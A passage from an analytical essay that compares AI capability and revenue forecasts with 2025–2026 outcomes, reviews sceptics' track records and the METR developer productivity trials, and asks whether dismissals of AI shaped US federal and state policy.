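| FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026. Median expert: 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Todd: 6 hours by the end of 2026. Median expert: 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
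| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecast proved wrong fastest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score to reach 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, the institute reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. Todd gives a higher figure for the end of 2025.

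But this benchmark is noisy. One reader of the institute's report pointed out that the question set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers. A model with a true success rate of 20% would have about a one-in-six chance of solving at least five. Organisers also count the best result from any model, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

The time horizon forecasts were also nearly out of date before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the deadline, METR published a result of just over 3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd's forecast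 of 6 hours seemed on track in October.

People who follow these measurements closely can make the same mistake. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 5 hours. In February, METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, and its corrected estimate was about 12 hours. Cotra, by then working at METR, explained the error in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If the time horizon doubles every d months, then after a year it will be

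5 × 2^(12/d) hours

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | About 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra started from the slowest trend and raised the result a little. Todd made a similar mistake, often choosing a figure halfway between the slow trend and the fast one. Both knew that progress might have sped up but gave the older data too much weight.

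Cotra's forecast may never be properly scored. METR had few tasks long enough to test Opus 4.6, so its 95% interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### A crowd that expected fast progress

Todd's phrase "almost everyone" is too strong, because one large group forecast benchmarks quite well. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was far more bullish than most experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the group's median forecasts with the results.

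| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
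| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

This crowd's FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, while Todd's forecast for a full year later was lower. The median forecast of 15 people in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was too optimistic, at 65.7%.

The crowd expected about three times as much public concern as there turned out to be, but only about half as much revenue. One reason for the low revenue forecast is that it started from a figure that was already months old. Another is that when two companies grow at different constant rates, their combined growth rate rises, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three-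 to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion. If OpenAI's revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and Anthropic's tenfold, their total will grow 4.4-fold in the first year and 5.6-fold in the second. A forecaster who repeats last year's growth rate will therefore predict too little revenue.

Growth like this cannot continue for long, and Todd may have expected too much of it. His median forecast for frontier companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and it was the only forecast he thought might have been too optimistic.

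### The forecast of 2054

The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a Millennium Prize problem, appeared in November 2026, about 28 years earlier.

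A strict judge might object that Alpöge guided part of the work on that proof. But Williams also mentions a computer-checked proof that AI produced for another Millennium problem earlier in the year, and Todd says AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was less wrong, although it answered an easier question. It estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help someone solve one. The experts' median was 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between AI's performance on hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and its performance on problems that require a new insight. Most experts also agreed at the end of 2025 that AI could not solve mathematical problems requiring novel insight.

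In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict such progress. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". About 15 months later, Todd counted Schmidt's forecast as correct. One remark does not establish Marcus's whole record, but he expressed no doubt in this one. If he had said that Schmidt was probably wrong, the outcome would have counted against him much less.

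Researchers have also moved their longer-term forecasts earlier. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents' estimate of when machines would outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the institute's panel likewise raised its estimate of AI's importance in 2040. The most common forecast among superforecasters rose in nine months from a "technology of the decade", comparable to credit cards, to a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity.

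Forecasters should revise their estimates when they see new evidence, but they should not be able to predict the direction of the revision. Someone who expects to raise an estimate next year has a reason to raise it today. Repeated revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that forecasters have been reacting too slowly, though two cases are limited evidence.

### Ed Zitron's predictions

The surveys give little information about prominent sceptics, who rarely take part. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the record of Zitron, the most widely cited sceptic he had seen. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said companies such as Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow.

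Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. In 2025, revenue grew by 15% at Alphabet, which owns Google, and by 17% at Microsoft. Luu also criticises Zitron's reasoning, which relied on an outside company's estimate that Facebook was losing users, although Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline and its revenue was rising.

These predictions were about businesses, so they are not underclaiming in Bowman's sense. The companies' growth refutes Zitron's explanation for why they were investing in AI, but it does not prove that AI is profitable, since the companies also earn money from advertising and other software.

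Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* adds that Luu found wrong predictions up to November 2025, and that most later ones were impossible to test or not yet due. When Vanity Fair asked about the mistakes, Zitron said he had learned a lot since 2024. In the same interview, he estimated that language models are "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry" without the financial engineering. OpenAI and Anthropic together had more than three times that revenue by July 2026, but Zitron can always attribute the difference to financial engineering.

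Luu does not habitually side with optimists. An earlier audit by Luu found that futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, who claims that 86% of his predictions have come true, were generally wrong. Luu chose Zitron because he is widely cited, so the Zitron audit shows that a sceptic can be influential despite a poor record, but not how accurate sceptics are on average.

### Predictions that came true late or not at all

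The best-known forecast of very fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, in which AI soon takes over improving AI. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) quotes the project's assessment that 2025 progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that a model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at that time was 74.5%. Todd cites a later assessment that AI had progressed at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed.

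The scenario was thus too fast, but much closer than the forecast of 2054. It was too slow on revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic had around $65 billion. The scenario's creators also did well in the AI Digest's survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413.

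Company leaders' predictions were also a little too early. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, listeners should have expected it in 6 to 18 months. That rule would have worked fairly well for capabilities, but it allows for a delay of up to a year, during which a hospital that had cancelled its recruitment because of the prediction could be short of staff.

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a press report that most economists still see little evidence of AI disrupting the job market, although they have begun to take the possibility seriously.

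Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Even if AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts expect annual GDP growth of only about 4%. In that case, they expect the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. These would be major changes, but the United States has had periods of equally fast growth. It is far too early to score this forecast, and an unchanged economy in 2026 is only weak evidence about 2050.

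### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

The best evidence that people overestimate AI's usefulness comes from a METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen software developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

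Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a survey of satisfied users. The developers also defined each task beforehand, so AI could not appear to help merely by producing more code. Earlier experiments had found large time savings, but often on artificial tasks. In one, developers built a very simple web server, and a model had probably seen many examples of that in training.

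The trial was small, however, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% to a 39% increase in completion time. Becker and colleagues stressed that the result applied to experienced people working on large projects they already knew, and that later models might well speed up the same work. METR (2025) describes a debate among its staff about whether to announce that AI had slowed the developers down or to emphasise only the gap between the developers' expectations and the result. The staff worried about how people would understand the finding because they thought AI was advancing quickly.

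In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so these results alone do not show that AI helped.

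The true benefit was probably larger, because the developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back certain tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. AI saves 20% of the time overall, but if the developer withholds the two tasks where it helps most, the measured saving will be only 5%.

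METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Developers found it hard to record their time when several AI agents were working at once. METR concluded that AI was likely helping these developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

Sceptics can fairly cite the first trial as evidence that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, which should also make everyone cautious about developers who now report enormous gains. But the models in the trial are nearly two years old, so citing the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI in December 2026 repeats the error Bowman found in the papers citing Jia and Liang.

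### Which predictions people choose to score

Nobody has scored a random sample of predictions about AI. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and his score sheet suggests he was, if anything, too cautious. He reports his errors in detail, but he also chose which forecasts to discuss.

People who collect failed predictions have reached the opposite conclusion. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 23 forecasters from 1950 to 2025, all but one of whom predicted faster progress than occurred. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. These examples are good reason to doubt predicted dates for human-level AI, but they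 do not show how often forecasters are too optimistic, because a list of failures leaves out the successes.

Such lists also overrepresent predictions that were too optimistic. A prediction that AI will do a job by 1985 can be checked in 1985, whereas a prediction that it will take at least a century can be shown wrong only if AI does the job sooner. Early pessimistic predictions can therefore remain unresolved long after early optimistic ones have failed.

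The choice of questions can make predictions look too low overall. Researchers usually introduce a benchmark when models do badly on it, so scores have much more room to rise than to fall. Developers then train their models to do well on the best-known benchmarks. Organisers could balance this by asking more often about things that AI still does badly, such as housework. Scores in mathematics, programming and hacking also often rise together, so errors on all of them during the same 18 months are not independent evidence of bias.

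The wording of a question can also matter. One question in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* presents scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even the slow scenario is very optimistic, partly because it includes capable household robots, which one bullish Wall Street forecast puts around 2035. If so, the panel's answers to that question may make its members seem more optimistic than they are. This criticism does not apply to the benchmark questions, for which panel members gave their own numbers.

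Prieto's analysis is less open to these problems, because the questions covered several subjects and the organisers had set them years earlier. It also found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, so this bias is probably real, though Todd's most dramatic examples may exaggerate its size.

### Separate scores for ability and effect

Suppose one forecaster predicts that models will score 30% on FrontierMath by late 2026 and that unemployment will barely change, while another predicts a score of 95% and mass unemployment. If models do score 95% and unemployment barely changes, each forecaster gets one prediction right. A combined accuracy score would then rate them equally, even though the first underestimated what models can do and the second overestimated their effect on the labour market.

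A model's benchmark performance can differ from its effect on real work, partly because benchmark tasks are unusually tidy. METR gives its tasks clear instructions, grades them automatically, and measures their length by how long they take a skilled person who is new to the project. Someone who knows the code might finish a two-hour task much faster. This helps explain how a model could do well on such tasks and still slow down developers with five years' experience of their own projects. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test is the only check.

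Revenue forecasts should also be scored separately. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as pessimists predict. The AI Digest survey partly supports this, except that revenue grew faster than even the optimists expected. Revenue shows that customers want a product, but doesn't prove that it helps them. The developers in METR's study wanted to use AI and believed it was helping, even though it slowed them down.

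Better forecasts of AI capabilities would not settle the disagreement about AI's economic effects. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about these effects mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and much less because they expected different rates of progress. An agency that protects hospital computers from attack should therefore give most weight to people who have forecast capabilities well, while a labour ministry needs forecasters with a good record on employment, who may be different people.

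## Whether dismissals of AI left policymakers unprepared

A government can consult forecasters with excellent records and still not act on what they tell it. Bowman feared that governments would prepare too little or too late if researchers understated AI. Anyone who believes this has happened needs to establish four steps:

1. Officials had a low estimate of what AI could do, or soon would.
2. They got that estimate from deflationary critiques.
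3. It changed a decision.
4. The decision left them worse prepared than they would otherwise have been.

Someone who gives each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole claim a 24% chance. The second step is especially hard to document because politicians seldom explain where they got an opinion. But officials in Washington publicly dismissed fears about AI in August 2025 and again in September 2026, and many of them gave reasons.

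### The White House after GPT-5

GPT-5 disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* blames a faulty system for choosing between models, tight limits on use and an unpopular change in the model's personality. The name also raised expectations, because people were used to each new number meaning a much bigger model, and GPT-5 wasn't one. On METR's measure of time horizon, it was exactly on the existing trend.

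Within days David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the post. Sacks meant predictions that one company's model would start to improve itself, leave its competitors behind and become a superintelligence. He argued that the leading models had similar benchmark scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were becoming more specialised. He also said that models still needed detailed prompts and people to check their output, and called predictions of catastrophic job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

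Similar scores are evidence against a runaway leader, but not against rapid progress. Suppose three companies' best models can complete tasks of 2, 1.8 and 1.6 hours. If each time horizon doubles every seven months, a year later they will be about 6.6, 5.9 and 5.2 hours. Every time horizon will have more than tripled, but the ratios between them will be the same. The *AI 2027* scenario put the arrival of AGI in 2027, so the lack of a runaway leader in August 2025 barely tested it.

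Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, went further, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful" and was "now effectively proven wrong". He promised to explain later. One disappointing product could not prove that AGI wasn't imminent, and a few weeks earlier an unreleased OpenAI model had earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

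Both men therefore expected less from AI in the near future than many of its developers did, which partly satisfies the first step. But Sacks praised the "strong improvement" in existing models and called it great engineering, so he was not belittling them.

The evidence for the second step is much weaker. Neither statement cites Bender, Marcus or any other academic critic. Sacks cited the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who had written that many models with similar capabilities would produce a balance of power. Marcus did not think the White House was listening to him. He wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that it got its ideas from popular podcasts that refused to let him reply, and that it built national policy on the false belief that AGI was near. He had a grievance, and his account does not fit Sacks very well, since Sacks co-hosts *All-In*, one of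 the podcasts Marcus names. Still, if Marcus had persuaded the White House, he would have had little reason to deny it.

Officials could also have learned from the companies to expect less. In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) contrasts the confidence about AGI that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed in January 2025 with his view in August that the term was not useful. According to Marcus, Krishnan felt misled when one of the creators of *AI 2027* later postponed its forecast. If officials came to dismiss AGI because of such reversals, the original fault was overclaiming by people in or close to the industry.

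Sacks also had a reason to oppose safety rules regardless of how capable the models were. He thought the most likely AI dystopia was an alliance of companies and the state that used "Trust & Safety" as an excuse for censorship. Someone with that fear might want less regulation of a powerful model than of a weak one.

### Decisions before and after GPT-5

Transformer predicted that policymakers would "no doubt" pick up on the story of a slowdown, and warned that people like Sacks might get "a false sense of security". But the order of events is evidence against GPT-5 having caused the administration's policy.

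| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes an order by President Biden that instructed AI companies to test models for safety and share the results with the government before release. |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance tells a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future. |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department takes the word "Safety" out of the name of its AI Safety Institute. |
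| August 2025 | GPT-5 disappoints users. Trump allows two American chipmakers, Nvidia and AMD, to sell AI chips in China if the government receives 15% of the revenue. |
| Spring 2026 | After the release of Mythos Preview to selected companies, the White House considers reviewing new models before release. |
| June 2026 | Trump signs an order asking companies for up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models. |
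| September 2026 | The White House announces another order and an agreement with the industry. |

The administration had thus dropped the testing requirements about seven months before GPT-5 came out. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, an essay warning that the launch would fool Washington into ignoring AGI, concedes this. It notes that a deal with the United Arab Emirates and the policy of seeking market share for American chips both preceded the launch, and that "Causation doesn't run backwards in time". The concession is persuasive because it weakens the essay's own warning.

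The chip agreement was the decision in the table closest in time to GPT-5's release. But Transformer cites reports that White House technology staff had not vetted the proposal, so their opinion of GPT-5 is unlikely to have decided the matter.

The evidence for the fourth step is stronger. For more than sixteen months, the government had no general arrangement for seeing test results before a model was released. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how Mythos then led officials to revive an idea they had mocked. They opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, while Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to show the government their models early. The renamed institute was to review the models, so the administration had kept some of the means to prepare.

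Yet the officials who made the earlier decisions don't seem to have thought AI was weak. In Paris, Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. Platformer takes the speech as evidence that officials thought fears about AI's capabilities were overstated. But Vance's words better fit a belief that AI posed little danger, since someone who thought models only recombined text would not call the industry transformative.

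Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts statements about AI by whether they are favourable, how effective the speaker thinks AI is, and how fast the speaker expects it to develop. "AI Hype" is favourable and treats AI as powerful and fast-moving. "AI Doom" shares those assumptions about power and speed but predicts harm. "AI Denial" starts from a low estimate of what AI can do, and Morris cites the stochastic parrots paper as an example of such an estimate. Vance's speech is much closer to Hype than to Denial under this scheme.

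The administration's policy after Mythos is also a problem for the preparation argument. Officials had seen and accepted evidence of a dangerous ability, but the review their order created was voluntary. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release. A more accurate view of AI led to more preparation, as Bowman would expect, but only as much as the administration's dislike of regulation allowed.

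### Congress and the warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees agreed. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

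Republican leaders did not treat the matter as urgent, and Trump called the warnings a hoax. Several politicians gave reasons for doubting the warnings or opposing quick action.

| Politician | Reason given | Does it depend on AI being weak? |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Ted Cruz | Giant companies want the government to protect their dominance | No |
| Senator Rick Scott | Businesses that ask for regulation want to avoid competition | No |
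| Representative Brad Knott | Big business wants to use big government against rivals | No |
| Representative Troy Downing | The urgency is false, and executives could stop their own work | Partly |
| Speaker Mike Johnson | Fears of extinction are overstated, companies can regulate themselves, and a moratorium would help China | Partly |
| Representative Ralph Norman | The subject is too complex to legislate on quickly | No |
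| President Trump | The warnings are a conspiracy, and the government already has power over the companies | Partly |

These reasons come from Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Prior's *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Distrust of the companies is the most common reason, and nobody in the table argued that language models lack understanding or only imitate their training data.

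Scott traced his suspicion to his time as governor of Florida, when, he told Raw Story, people asked him for regulation "all the time." He left that job in 2019, before Bender and her colleagues published their best-known critiques. Hype critics make a similar accusation about talk of catastrophe, but a politician can suspect a business of wanting protection without having read them.

Cruz and Trump disagree about the motive. Cruz thinks regulation would protect the largest companies, whereas Trump, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own businesses. A particular rule might do either, so anyone who suspects a company's motive needs evidence about the rule as well as the company. Neither theory explains Coxon's warning very well, since he gave up his job and his shares in Anthropic to issue it.

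Downing asked why executives who were so afraid did not stop. One answer is that a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a competitor without making anyone safer. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule for everyone and keep working until there is one. A company that did not believe its own warnings would also keep working, so the executives' failure to stop does not show whether they are sincere.

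The clearest remark about credibility came from a senior Democrat on a House committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously. This member thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who bring such extreme predictions usually undermine "their credibility". Bowman had warned that critics would lose their audience by understating AI, but this legislator discounted a warning because it seemed overstated. Both reactions are consistent with the research on witnesses, in which people trusted speakers whose confidence matched their accuracy, but this record of what legislators said shows only the reaction to overstatement.

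It is also unclear whether disbelief determined what Congress did. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the midterm elections, and lawmakers already disagreed about what a bill should contain. Cruz was working on one with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted stronger federal standards and independent testing. Cruz's distrust of the companies had not stopped him from negotiating, although *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) names OpenAI as the most supportive of his committee's talks. Alarmed leaders could have changed the timetable, but they would still have needed a majority to pass a bill.

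Republicans also disagreed among themselves. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to regulate itself first. Senator Josh Hawley was promoting a bill, written with a Democrat, that would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chairs the House AI task force, told reporters that there had been "some warning shots lately" and that he feared a disaster like Chernobyl. He believed Trump was objecting to excessive regulation, not to all oversight.

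At the end of the month, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them, Robles reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). Johnson offered "steady hands" but proposed no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Vance had defended much the same policy in Paris, before GPT-5, Mythos or Coxon's warning.

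### What the public and legislators believe about language models

Most people in the survey by Battiston and colleagues did not know that chatbots work by prediction, which is the main technical point of deflationary critiques. Many presumably would have known this if the critiques had shaped opinion widely. Those who did not know it are unlikely to have concluded that AI is weak *because* it predicts words, but they may still have picked up the critiques' conclusion from a headline.

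Public indifference could have affected politicians more than dismissals of AI did. Hardly any Americans considered technology the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. A representative who wanted to be re-elected had little reason to spend time on AI, however capable it was.

The evidence about legislators is mostly anecdotal. Reporters quote members who agree to talk, and often choose those with striking opinions. Even if the "dozens" who called for action numbered 60, they would make up about 11% of the 535 members of Congress, and their statements would be weak evidence of what the rest believed. The anonymous Democrat supported a special committee on AI partly because it would be "a waste" for the member's own staff to learn the subject in depth. Some legislators may have no settled estimate of what models can do and expect colleagues to form one.

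In *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, Rusbridger considers ignorance the main problem. He recalls a senator who asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money if it was free, and compares AI to the financial derivatives that few British MPs understood before the 2008 crash. He also asked ChatGPT how many of the 650 MPs had the expertise to question AI companies properly, and it named one. ChatGPT is a poor source for that figure, but the comparison with 2008 is a good one, because most of the expertise was again inside the firms that needed supervision. Ignorance explains why politicians depend on other people's judgment, but it doesn't explain why some of them dismissed the warnings, because an official who knows little about AI could expect either too much or too little of it.

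### Scherer and the neglected bubble

In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, rejects the first step altogether. He argues that American politicians of both parties already assume AI will transform the world. He calls even those who attack its effects on electricity bills or children's mental health "critics, not skeptics". In his view, they neglect the danger that investors have bet the economy on a transformation that may come late or not at all.

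Scherer's main example is Senator Sanders, who warned in a 2025 report that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs within ten years. The figure came from asking ChatGPT to analyse job descriptions. Sanders later warned the Senate about superintelligence and met Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One senator cannot represent Congress, but Vance's speech also fits Scherer's description. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* fits it too, as it criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for using investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to help American firms win a race to AGI.

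If Scherer is right about what politicians assume, the preparation argument has a different weakness. Bowman expected people who recognised AI's power to prepare for its dangers, but an official can accept that AI is powerful and decide that the country must develop it first. The experiment by Battiston and colleagues also suggests this weakness, since people who read an optimistic statement about AI wanted less government intervention.

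Scherer's financial argument deserves attention from people who think AI is very capable. He writes that eight technology companies heavily invested in AI make up nearly 40% of the S&P 500's value. He also writes that large technology companies are expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, and that they are borrowing a growing share of it. For comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion in July.

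Many of the loans fall due within a few years, so even a successful technology could bring in revenue too slowly to repay them. In an invented example, a company with $2 billion in annual revenue needs $10 billion in the third year to repay a loan. It expects revenue to double every year, which would bring in $16 billion that year. If revenue grows by 50% a year instead, it will more than triple to $6.75 billion, but the company still won't be able to repay the loan.

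But Scherer also tells policymakers that AI itself is "bullshit", which the financial argument doesn't require. He takes the term from Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, scientists at the University of Washington, who call language models "bullshit machines" because they produce statements without regard to truth. He infers from this that errors will never go away, that agents tend to amplify them, and that fears of mass job loss are as speculative as fears of extinction. He supports the point about jobs with the METR trial in which AI slowed programmers by 19%, but he underclaims in the way Bowman described by not mentioning that the models dated from early 2025 or that METR's later results suggested that AI sped programmers up.

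Scherer's essay is therefore the clearest case here of an academic critique reaching policy debate. The critique's link to policy advice is documented, but there is no documented case of an official following that advice, and Scherer complains that officials believe the opposite. A minister who did follow it might prepare well for a stock market crash but badly for an AI system that can break into hospital networks.

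### Preparations by the states

Legislators in three large states did pass AI laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes all three, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives more detail on the Illinois law.

| State | Takes effect | Main provisions for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
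| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

California's SB 53 is a useful test of the fear that GPT-5's poor reception would make preparation seem less urgent. SB 53 was still a bill when GPT-5 came out, and Transformer reported that month that a technology trade association was urging Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose it. GPT-5's reception did not stop Newsom and the legislature from enacting the bill, which took effect less than five months after the model's release.

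State and federal politicians also had access to the same critics, models and warnings, so their different decisions are hard to explain by deflationary critiques alone. Attitudes to regulation, the influence of technology companies and the rivalry with China are more likely causes, particularly since federal officials mentioned all three.

These laws are modest preparations. They mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, which helps a government notice danger but does not by itself repair vulnerable software or help people who lose their jobs. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of them. Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits, but a model released in January 2027 could be several generations old by the time they begin.

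The states may also lose some of this authority. In spring 2026, Platformer cited a report that Trump officials were pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills. In Congress, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have proposed a bill that would require safety frameworks nationally and override state laws on AI development for three years. Both want more federal oversight, and Obernolte has been among the most worried Republicans, so they are not proposing the bill because they think AI is weak. If it took effect in early 2027 and covered the Illinois law, it could suspend the first two years of audits.

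## How to state abilities that change within months

An auditor examining an AI developer under the Illinois law will have to describe what its models can do, and officials may still be relying on that description after the developer has replaced the models. Any public claim about AI can go out of date in the same way, but some fairly simple habits reduce the problem.

### Bowman's rule for reporting a failure

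Bowman proposed a rule for people who write or review papers about a model's failures. The writer should make clear:

1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is significantly less capable than the best current models in that field;
3. whether someone deliberately set up the test to trick that model or one like it.

He took the idea from the "Bender Rule", named after Emily Bender, who had asked researchers to name the languages they study.

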